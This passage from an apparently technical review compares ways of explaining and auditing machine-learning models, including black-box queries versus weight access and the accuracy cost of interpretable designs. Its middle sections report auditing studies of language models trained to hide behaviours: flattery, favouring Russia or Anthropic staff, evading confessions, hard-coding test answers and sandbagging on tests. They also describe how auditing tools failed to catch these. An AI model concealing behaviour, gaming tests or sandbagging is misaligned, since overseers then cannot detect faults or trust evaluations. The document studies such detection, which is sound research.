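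Developers can reduce this problem by hiding random parts of the inputs during training, so that the model learns to handle missing pieces. Diffusion language models are already trained this way, because they learn by filling in blanks. Steerling-8B, a language model built to be interpretable, was also trained on masked text. But an outside investigator can't retrain a company's model, and one of the main attractions of black-box methods was that they could explain a model without rebuilding it. The impossibility theorem also still applies to models trained on masked inputs. In the one-input example, the attribution was uninformative even though every input between −1 and 1 could be ordinary.

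### Why methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that different explanation methods often give widely different results for the same output. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) lists this finding among many negative results about explanations of single outputs.

The credit score 2*a* + *bc* shows how methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Occlusion gave the job 1 point, while its Shapley value was 0.5 or 0, depending on the baseline. Each number is the correct answer to a different question, and "how important was the job?" could mean any of them.

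Even the scale of the output can affect whether an explanation is true of the model. Delaunay tested language models with instructions to treat a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words. When either of two words was enough, KernelSHAP recovered this pattern in 57% to 82% of cases if it explained the probability, and in 89% to 100% if it explained the logarithm of the odds (log-odds), using the same queries. Removing one of two sufficient reasons barely changes a probability near 1. In another of Delaunay's examples, removing one of two warning signs from a patient's notes lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

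*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an input that is irrelevant to a prediction can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and concludes that Shapley values will mislead people who use them to measure importance. Consider a rule that refuses only applicants who have a job but no home. For someone with both, the home guarantees approval whatever the job entry contains. If all four combinations are equally common, the job's Shapley value is still −1/8, because having a job makes refusal more likely when the home entry is unknown. The value is correct as an average, but an applicant would probably take it to mean that their job had counted against them.

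### What one explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask how much a single explanation teaches someone about a model. They start with a set of functions the model could be and remove those that conflict with its output for one person or with the explanation of that output. They call the explanation *informative* if adding it to the output leaves a set of functions less able to fit random labels, a standard measure of complexity. Shapley values are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but they become informative when the depth is limited. Neither gradients nor counterfactuals are informative if the model could be any differentiable function, but counterfactuals become informative when the output can't change too steeply.

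Günther and colleagues present this as a mathematical rejection of the idea that any model can be explained. It counts against the strong claim for queries, at least where the explanation is a few numbers about one output. But their standard is severe, since no single query narrows down a class of models that can behave in any way on other inputs. An applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough has still learned something useful, though without knowing more about the model they can't infer that £46,000 would also have been enough.

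The developer could provide the missing information by stating how far the explanation holds, for example that each input has nearly the same effect for all applicants with similar records. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when they come with such a statement and the model's slopes are bounded. They doubt that current explanations of single outputs would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation.

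### Checking explanations that someone else provides

A company may give people a dishonest explanation. A developer can make a harmful model look harmless in explanations that come from changed inputs. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether customers or an outside auditor could catch false explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations that people have received.

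An explanation here is a simple rule together with the region where it is supposed to hold. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refuses everyone with an income between £28,000 and £32,000 and debts above £10,000. An auditor who wants to know how often the model breaks such a rule within its region needs records of other people in that region.

An audit needs an amount of data roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population that the smallest region covers. If a region covers one applicant in a million, an auditor with 100,000 records will usually have no one else in that region to compare. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no way of combining the records avoids this in general, but that an audit is feasible when the regions are large enough.

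The regions that explanations cover tend to shrink quickly as the number of inputs grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data that lie on three spheres, one inside another, where the model gives one label to the middle sphere and the opposite label to the other two. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that covers a ball around the point is either wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of the data, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than a billionth of the data. The problem may be less severe with real data, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of images to cover extremely small regions as well.

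Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data. But part of the difficulty is that the auditor in their framework can't choose inputs. An auditor who could query the model freely could make up 1,000 applicants inside a region and estimate how often the rule fails there, with a typical error of less than 2 percentage points. The invented applicants would have to resemble real ones, or the audit would measure how the model extrapolates. A rule that passed could still mislead in other ways, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out.

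This kind of audit doesn't work for Shapley values, because they don't come with a region or a rule that other people's decisions could contradict. An auditor can recompute them if the company discloses its baseline and allows queries. Without both, a customer has almost no way to tell whether the company made the values up.

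## Direct tests of queries against access to internals

It would count against the strong claim for queries if investigators who could see inside models kept finding faults that queries missed, as Casper and colleagues would expect. Researchers can test this by building a known fault into a model and comparing how often auditors find it with and without access to the model's weights or activations. In recent tests the auditor is usually a language model, which can repeat the same audit many times without remembering the answer.

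### Auditing models through their predictions alone

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict what will happen to stroke patients. They started by training eight models on records from a large clinical trial, using 25 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. There were four kinds of model (logistic regression, explainable boosting machines, boosted trees and neural networks), and each kind predicted two outcomes. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model:

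- One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as older patients with a particular symptom. It lowered their log-odds by 1, which turns a risk of 30% into about 14%.
- One reversed the effect of an established risk factor, much as the pneumonia model did with asthma.
- One had a sudden jump or drop in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

Astra could write code to run a model on any patients it made up, but it saw only the predictions. It audited each model three times without knowing which models had flaws. Each audit produced a surrogate model and a list of problems that a program could check.

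Astra's surrogates matched the models closely on later patients, with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.959 for an analyst's surrogates. But Astra's typically had 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, and few doctors would read a description that long.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three failures were all on one model, whose reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of all those reversed. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and Liu and Yang put the plausible range for the success rate at 80% to 99%. A script they wrote to find the flaws found all 24. They wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra didn't get that list, but its prompt did ask for problems of the same three kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra would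 find a kind of flaw it hadn't been told about.

Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. To pass, a reported effect had to appear in the model's average behaviour, and jumps and subgroup errors had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds. Liu and Yang later re-examined the 655 failures. In 412 cases the effect was real but too small to pass, and in another 79 it held for at least 5% of patients. They could not find the effects described in the other 164, about 15% of all the reports checked.

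They chose these categories after seeing the results, but the categories seem more informative than the original check because a report of a small effect can be accurate. Long lists of small effects are still a nuisance, and Astra listed an average of 17 problems for the models without planted flaws. It ranked the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful audits. But it usually ranked a problem first for the clean models too, and about half the time Liu and Yang could not find that problem in the model.

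An accurate account of a model is also only weak evidence about patients. Astra extracted 601 unexpected relationships from the clean models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of facts.

Liu and Yang also ran audits in which Astra's code could use the weights of the two neural networks without planted flaws. The surrogates from these audits had a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. The difference is very small and comes from only six audits with weights. These audits also did not test whether weights help to find flaws. Liu and Yang added each flaw to the output of a finished model, so its weights contained no trace of the flaw.

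The study also doesn't test an auditor who doesn't know the architecture, because every prompt named the kind of model. For logistic regression, the prompt also said that the model used splines and two pairwise interactions, which greatly narrows the set of possible functions. Astra's surrogates were most accurate for these models (0.995) and least accurate for neural networks (0.941), whose name reveals little about the function they compute. But the logistic regressions were probably also the simplest functions, so these figures don't show how much the information helped. Repeating the audits without that information in the prompt would help measure its effect.

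### What weights added in small networks

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), compared access to weights with queries more thoroughly. It used neural networks with 105 to 38,401 weights, trained on simulated patients. Most had 20 inputs, ten of which were invented laboratory values, so Astra could not use medical knowledge to guess their effects. The risk rose in some networks once one value passed a threshold, and in others only when two values were both high. Some networks had no planted relationship.

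When Astra had to read the weights as a list of numbers, without running any code, it found the planted relationship in all 12 audits of networks with 353 weights. In networks with 3,457 weights, it found the threshold in three of three audits, but the combination of two values in only one of three. Astra wrote that it could not do all the arithmetic, and it instead described the network near a single typical patient.

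Once Astra could run code, it found the planted relationship in all 39 audits of networks that had one, including 12 audits that used predictions alone. It raised no false alarms in 21 audits of networks without a planted relationship. In the audits without weights, its estimates of the relationship's strength were all within 10% of the true value. Another network had learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all three audits with the weights and all three without them.

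So being able to run experiments mattered much more than seeing the weights. But these prompts also described the architecture, and the networks were smooth functions of a few inputs, which are the easiest kind to learn from queries. A relationship that appears only for one combination of 20 facts would be much harder to find.

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) included a flaw more like that. Its networks, most of which had 433 weights and biases, decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan can go to an automatic planner or needs a physicist. Some networks ignored one of the four rules they were supposed to follow, and some used the wrong threshold. Others had a hidden trigger. They were supposed to send a physicist any request that referred to an organ nobody had outlined, but they often sent such a request to the automatic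 planner if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, in a range of 80 to 400.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found the flaw in 16 of 18 networks by reading the weights without running code. In a separate test, it could not see the weights but could submit up to 150 requests of its own design. It found the flaw in all five networks it tried that ignored a rule or used a wrong threshold, taking two or three minutes each, while reading the weights took up to tens of minutes. With each method it found only one of the three triggers, in a different network each time. Nusrat and Nusrat also note that people can build triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal.

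Opus had trouble recognising healthy networks from their weights. It cleared only two of five without being pressed for an answer, and it reported a nonexistent fault in another. Nusrat and Nusrat avoided this problem by writing the four rules as a program and comparing its decisions with each network's on about 400,000 requests. The comparison separated every flawed network from every healthy one in less than a second. This method works well, but only when someone can state the right answer for every input.

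Repairing a network directly required access to its weights. Opus fixed all 16 networks in which it had found the flaw, typically by changing three numbers. Retraining on correctly labelled requests also fixed them, but changed nearly every number in each network.

### Language models that hide a behaviour

Language models accept far more inputs than these clinical models, so a hidden behaviour should be harder to find with queries. To test this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of the open language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering its users, quietly favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

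For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that displayed it and others on invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to stop the models from admitting to the behaviour. One trained the models to imitate evasive answers, and the other also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours, this makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it in 13 configurations, one in which it could only chat with the target model and 12 in which it could also use one extra tool. They ran each configuration 16 times on every target model. At the end of each run, the auditor made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

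| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuing plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and starting the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and "honesty" steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are black-box, but using them requires knowing how chat models work. Developers first train a language model to continue text of all kinds, then train it on conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. The first tool leaves out the markers and lets the model continue ordinary text. The second ends the prompt with the marker that opens the user's turn, so that the model writes what a user might say. The third supplies the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model finish it.

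Someone who knew only that text goes in and text comes out would be unlikely to think of these queries. This suggests that knowledge about a model can help people design better tests as well as narrow the hypotheses to test. But the knowledge used here is mostly about the training format, and a model with a different architecture could use the same format. Also, an ordinary chat interface doesn't let people remove the markers or write the start of an answer.

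Letting the model write the user's messages was especially good at exposing its special treatment of Anthropic's staff. The auditor rarely discovered this behaviour by chatting, since the auditor had little reason to claim to work at Anthropic. But the model had learned from conversations with Anthropic's staff, so when it wrote the user's part, it often invented a user who worked there. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. A secret trigger can therefore be much easier to find than the code of a 20-bit lock if the model tends to produce the trigger itself.

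White-box tools helped with only some of the models. Sheshadri and colleagues tried two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, and two tools that translate activations into words. For models trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive answers, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference when such models had been trained on conversations instead of documents. When training had penalised confessions, auditors with white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than auditors who could only chat with the models.

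A tool can make an auditor worse by distracting it. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the auditor then wasted time investigating them. In other cases the auditor failed to use a good clue from the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might use the same tools better.

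The comparison between black-box and white-box tools was also uneven. In the three most successful configurations, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts each time the auditor used the tool. Without the helper, the same three tools did no better than chat alone. The autoencoders and the tools that translate activations always used the same 50 general prompts. Part of the black-box advantage may therefore come from trying a wider range of prompts. White-box tools might improve a lot if they also examined activations on prompts the auditor chose.

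Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that favoured internal access, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. In their own experiments, neither kind of access was close to sufficient for the hardest group of models. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% for that group, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

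### The same ten queries for every method

A fairer comparison would give every method the same queries. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues did this in *Pando* (2026) with 720 small language models, each trained to follow a hidden decision tree. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car using one to four of ten listed facts about it. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 the model's decisions on ten random inputs and prompted it to infer the rule. Another language model then applied the proposed rule to new inputs.

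Some of the 720 models had learned to explain their true rule, some had learned to give a false explanation, and some had learned no explanation. The table shows how often the proposed rule predicted the model's decision. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Evidence | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten queries | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten queries and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
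| Ten queries and RelP, a method based on gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ten queries and a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when its explanations were true, but was worse than not asking when they were false. The two gradient methods helped in every case, adding roughly 3 to 5 percentage points when explanations were absent or false. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that reads provisional next words from a middle layer gave no reliable benefit. Most of these methods' scores reflected which facts were in the input, while the gradients reflected which facts affected the decision.

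Access to gradients helped most when there were few queries. With three queries instead of ten and no true explanation, RelP led by about 10 points, and its lead shrank as the number of queries grew. This is good evidence that internal access can reduce the number of queries an investigator needs.

The program in the last row of the table shows the benefit of knowing the form of the rule. It used no language model and had no access to internals. It generated decision trees that agreed with the ten queries and combined their predictions by vote. When the explanations were false, it did almost as well as RelP. Knowing the rule's form seems to have helped nearly as much as the gradients did, though it may not account for the whole gain, since the program also differs from GPT-5.1 in other ways.

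Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can help. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output provides about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the queries and the model's explanation already provide. The best achievable accuracy then rises by at most

√(*I* / 2),

where *I* is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If *I* is 0.02, for example, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. A tool that only repeats what the queries have already shown adds nothing, even if its output looks informative.

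### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested white-box tools on behaviours that had arisen by themselves. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The names are misleading, because the function adds "min" to a random number below "max". With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after an automated investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

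Karvonen and colleagues collected 1,294 claims like this about Gemma, each predicting that a particular edit to a prompt would substantially change how often some behaviour occurred. They ran the edits to find out which claims were true. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims without running the edits. It saw the original conversation, and in some tests it could also use a tool that reads Gemma's activations.

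None of the three tools helped. Opus had an AUC of 0.814 with the conversation alone (0.5 is chance). Its AUC was 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder, 0.810 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations), and 0.808 with a tool that writes a description of each activation. The tools also didn't help with a smaller target model, or when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Gemini did much worse with the written descriptions.

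The main problem seems to be that the tools showed which concepts were active but not which one caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues checked the written descriptions for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement of the cause for only three. Some descriptions pointed to the wrong cause. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

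This compares seeing activations with seeing a single conversation, so it isn't evidence that queries beat every white-box method. Opus couldn't change activations or trace how one affected another, because that would have come close to running the experiment. But the original questions were easy to answer with queries. For the randomNum mistake, it was enough to run the model on the edited prompt 30 times.

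### How planted answers affect the results

Karvonen and colleagues' tools had all worked in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours. The researchers suggest that training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusual concepts in its activations. For instance, if a model is trained to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. This wouldn't have explained the randomNum mistake, because the cause of that mistake was in the prompt. Tests with planted behaviours may therefore make white-box tools look better than they are in ordinary use.

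The result of a test can depend as much on how researchers plant a behaviour as on the tool being tested. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of training small language models to have harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. The training was adjusted so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. Auditors using activation oracles still identified the habit only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another trained model's answers, compared with 41.1% in the others.

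Planted behaviours can favour black-box methods too. In AuditBench, the tool that continues plain text did best on models trained on many documents describing the behaviour, succeeding more than 80% of the time, because these models tended to write similar documents. The flaws in the stroke models were also large and of kinds that the prompt described. Natural faults may be smaller, rarer and harder to describe in advance, and it isn't clear whether that would hurt queries or internal access more.

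The choice of score may also favour queries. Most of these experiments count an auditor as successful if it correctly says what a model does, and queries measure this directly. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues also scored how well each proposed rule named the facts that the hidden rule used. For models with no explanation, RelP led queries alone by 16.8 points on this score, compared with 4.7 points on predicting decisions. Gradients often showed which facts mattered but not the exact thresholds, which earned little credit on the prediction score.

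Even the score for naming the right facts measures behaviour, since enough queries could also show which facts affect a decision. An auditor wouldn't score higher on any of these measures for telling the clock network from the pizza network when both give the same answers. The same may be true of working out whether a language model behaved well only because it had silently recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues defend scoring by behaviour as a way to check tools before people use them on such questions, because a tool that can't explain a behaviour when researchers know the cause deserves less trust when they don't. This is a good reason to doubt the three tools they tested, but other white-box methods could still do better.

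## What interpretable designs cost in accuracy on tables and images

People can find a flaw in a list of three rules without an elaborate audit, but a model that simple may be somewhat less accurate than a black box. In 2018 Rudin expected the difference to be small, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. Black boxes for tables have improved a great deal since then, and the gap between the best of them and interpretable models has grown.

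### The gap on ordinary tables

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard of models for tabular data that researchers keep adding to. It uses 51 datasets with 500 to 250,000 training rows each, on subjects such as credit, customer satisfaction and the strength of concrete. The ranked models include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a curve for each input and a surface for some pairs of inputs.

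The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as chess does. If one model's rating is *D* points higher than another's, it should do better on a fraction

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

of datasets, so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. A random forest with standard settings has a rating of 1,000.

A model could win nearly every time by a tiny margin, so the leaderboard also reports *improvability*, the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's. The error is 1 minus the AUC for yes-or-no questions and the root mean squared error for numerical predictions.

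When the leaderboard opened in 2025, the best version of the EBM had a rating of 1,292, and the leader, a neural network called RealMLP, had 1,569. At those ratings, RealMLP should beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the best EBM ranked 58th of 99 entries, many of which were versions of the same model. The new leader, Kumo-Tabular, should beat it on 98% of datasets.

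| Model | Elo rating | Improvability, yes-or-no and other categories | Improvability, numerical predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 988 | 32.1% | 38.7% |

Kumo-Tabular is a *tabular foundation model*, a neural network pretrained on many other tables. It reads a new dataset's training rows as context and predicts the remaining rows without further training. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten entries were all tabular foundation models or systems that automatically select and combine models.

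Based on the improvability figures, Kumo-Tabular's errors were roughly 16% to 17% lower than the EBM's. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.850, Kumo-Tabular would typically have about 0.876. Selbæk and Hammer found a gap of the same relative size between black boxes and an additive model. LightGBM, a standard black box for tables, had errors only about 3% lower than the EBM's when predicting categories and 7% lower when predicting numbers.

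This helps to explain why Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when they compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. Their conclusion still looks about right when additive models are compared with boosted trees, but it is hard to defend when they are compared with the foundation models that have appeared since.

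In one respect, the leaderboard probably understates how much accuracy readable models lose. The best EBM entry averages the predictions of many EBMs with different settings. When they predict a number, the average is still a sum of curves and surfaces, though possibly with more terms, but an average of predicted probabilities is generally not such a sum on the log-odds scale, so it can't be read as one set of graphs. The EBM that used only its best settings had a rating of 1,220, and even that averaged models trained on different parts of the data.

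The leaderboard may overstate how much accuracy interpretable models lose, because it compares all models on the data as it is. Erickson and colleagues note that better inputs could improve the results and change the ranking. An interpretable model can help people find what to correct in the data, as one did in Rudin's work on the electrical grid.

TabArena is also limited to tasks where new cases resemble the old ones. *Beyond IID* (2026) adds harder tasks, such as making predictions for a group, like a hospital, that was not in the training data. It tested 11 models on 142 datasets, and boosted trees and conventional neural networks still beat foundation models when the data was grouped this way or had more than 100,000 rows. *TabAbax* shows that by October 2026, newer foundation models held the top ten places over all 142 datasets. The tests did not include EBMs, so it is uncertain how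 much accuracy would be lost by choosing one for a new hospital.

### A task with almost no gap

An average over many datasets can be a poor guide to a particular decision. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten kinds of model trained to identify people who had ever had a heart attack, using 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey. With 37 inputs, the EBM had an AUC of 0.8430. The best model, a foundation model called TabICL, had 0.8440, and ordinary logistic regression had 0.8405.

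The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies had also used two inputs that often follow the discovery of heart disease: a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan. Including them raised every model's AUC by about 0.05, or 50 times the gap between the EBM and TabICL. A programme that screens for undiagnosed heart disease can't rely on these inputs.

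The EBM was also much faster, scoring 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

The readable model was easier to repair, but boosted trees could be repaired almost as well without anyone reading them. At the chosen risk threshold, the EBM detected a smaller share of women's heart attacks than of men's, with a difference of 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the difference only to 4.3 points, because other inputs carried related information. Editing those terms instead and adjusting the starting level for each sex reduced it to 1.0. For boosted trees, using a separate threshold for each sex reduced the difference to 1.1 points.

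TabICL is no longer among the strongest foundation models, so a current one might have done slightly better. But with more than 265,000 training records, very different models had nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that no model could predict much better from the survey data.

### Why a simple model often does as well

Let *L*(*f*) be the error of a model *f*, and let *f*\* be the best model in some class *F*. The *Rashomon set* contains every model that is almost as good:

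{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ },

where θ is the extra error that the builder will accept. If the best loan model has an error of 20% and θ is 1 percentage point, every model with an error of 21% or less is in the set. The *Rashomon ratio* is the fraction of the whole class that is in the set.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that when this set is large, it is likely to contain a simple model, and proves that it does under certain assumptions. We can picture models as points in a space, where models that make similar predictions are close together. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance *r*, and the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball of radius *r*, then the simple model nearest the ball's centre lies in the ball and therefore in the set. So a builder can have good reason to expect an accurate simple model to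 exist before searching for one.

Noise tends to make the set larger. Imagine that a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong at random, perhaps because clerks made mistakes. A model whose true error is *e* will then appear to have an error of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*e*.

If 30% of the labels are wrong, a true accuracy difference of 5 percentage points between two models shrinks to a measured difference of 2 points. More models then fall within any fixed margin of the best one.

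This calculation is about errors in the records, which don't make the simple model truly as good as a more complicated one. But much of the noise in data about people comes from unrecorded events that partly determine, for example, whether someone is arrested or repays a loan. A more complicated model can't predict those events either, which may explain the results on the COMPAS data.

The way analysts usually train models adds to the effect. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios through analysts' usual choices. For example, an analyst who sees a complicated model fail on new records will often switch to a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class may perform nearly as well as its best model.

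Semenova and colleagues also give reasons why models in the set tend to differ more in their predictions as noise increases. Two loan models can therefore have the same overall accuracy and disagree about many applicants. Choosing the readable model can deny a loan to an applicant whom the other model would have approved, even though the choice doesn't lower overall accuracy.

Evidence that the gap is small is older than this theory. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The paper recommends starting with a linear model or a small tree and adding complexity in stages, so that builders can see how much each stage helps.

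### When the argument fails

The argument depends on there being a simple model that closely approximates an accurate one, and some tasks have none. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when an odd number of 20 facts are true, and all combinations are equally common. A model that adds up curves for single facts and surfaces for pairs can do no better than guessing, because knowing any two facts doesn't help predict the answer. Few tables are like this, but photographs have a milder form of the problem because single pixels mean so little.

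The argument is also weaker when the outcome is precise and follows a complicated pattern. This may be why the EBM was further behind LightGBM at predicting numbers than at predicting categories. Some of the numerical datasets contain physical measurements, such as the noise from an aircraft wing section, which are probably less random than people's behaviour.

A better black box can also show that a readable model gives up more accuracy than it seemed to. Suppose a bank will accept a readable model whose AUC is at most 0.01 below that of the best black box. Its readable model has an AUC of 0.900 and its best black box has 0.905, so the readable model is acceptable. If a foundation model then reaches 0.917 on the same data, the gap grows to 0.017 and the readable model is no longer acceptable. The bank has learned that its old black box was not close to the highest AUC achievable on that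 data.

Another readable model might still match the new one. Foundation models have an advantage on small datasets because they have already learned from other tables, and an EBM trained on 600 rows may miss good curves that exist. The theory alone doesn't provide a method for finding them.

### Making part of a foundation model readable

Builders may not have to choose between a foundation model and a fully readable one. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last step of a foundation model with a weighted average of the answers in the training data:

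prediction = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*y*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Here *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the known outcome for training record *i*, and the weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is larger when the network computes a higher similarity between that record and the new case. If three earlier borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first defaulted, the predicted risk of default is 50%, and a loan officer can look up all three borrowers' records.

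The explanation is less useful if thousands of records each have a tiny weight. Miftachov and colleagues measure this by the perplexity of the weights,

exp(−Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> log *w*<sub>*i*</sub>),

which is roughly the number of records that matter. Twenty equal weights have a perplexity of 20, and the weights in the loan example have a perplexity of about 2.8.

On 55 datasets, their models performed about as well as existing foundation models, so this kind of readability seems to reduce accuracy very little. But the loan officer can see only which borrowers the model used, not why it treated them as similar. The doctors in the pneumonia project could not have learned from the weights that asthma lowered the predicted risk for everyone.

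### Classifying pictures by their resemblance to examples

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, makes part of an image classifier readable in a similar way. It is the kind of network that Rudin recommended for photographs. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains how it works:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid, in which a list of numbers describes each region.
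2. Each *prototype* is a list of numbers of the same kind, which the network learned in training. The program measures the squared distance between the prototype and every region of the grid, and a small distance gives a high similarity.
3. For each species, the program multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up. It then converts the totals into probabilities.

In symbols, the total for species *c* is

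Σ<sub>*p*</sub> *w*<sub>*cp*</sub>*s*<sub>*p*</sub>,

where *s*<sub>*p*</sub> is the picture's similarity to prototype *p*, and *w*<sub>*cp*</sub> is the weight of that prototype for the species. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 3 to a sparrow's head and 2 to its throat, and both weights are 1. Those two parts then add 5 to the total for that sparrow. To show people what a prototype stands for, the program finds the patch of a training photograph that is closest to it.

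Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as the same image network without prototypes. Several ProtoPNets combined were as accurate as some of the best image models of the time, but a combination has more prototypes for people to check.

Medical versions had similar results. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, concluded that ProtoPNet's interpretability did not reduce its performance. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) reports that Gen-ProtoPNet, a variant that allows prototypes of different shapes, was right 87.27% of the time, while its baseline was right 88.54% of the time. Gen-ProtoPNet therefore made about 11% more mistakes than its baseline.

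These results measure how much accuracy a network loses when prototypes are added and the rest stays the same, but not how far ProtoPNet is behind the strongest image models of 2026. The EBM fell further behind on tables because black boxes improved, and ProtoPNet may have fallen further behind on images for the same reason.

ProtoPNet needs only one label per picture, such as the species, so nobody has to mark the head or throat. But the 2021 review found that prototype networks were harder to train than ordinary ones, partly because there were few established techniques for training them. According to the review, noise or JPEG compression can also change an image's similarity to the prototypes. A compressed photograph may therefore match different prototypes even if it looks the same to a person.

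### Concept bottleneck models

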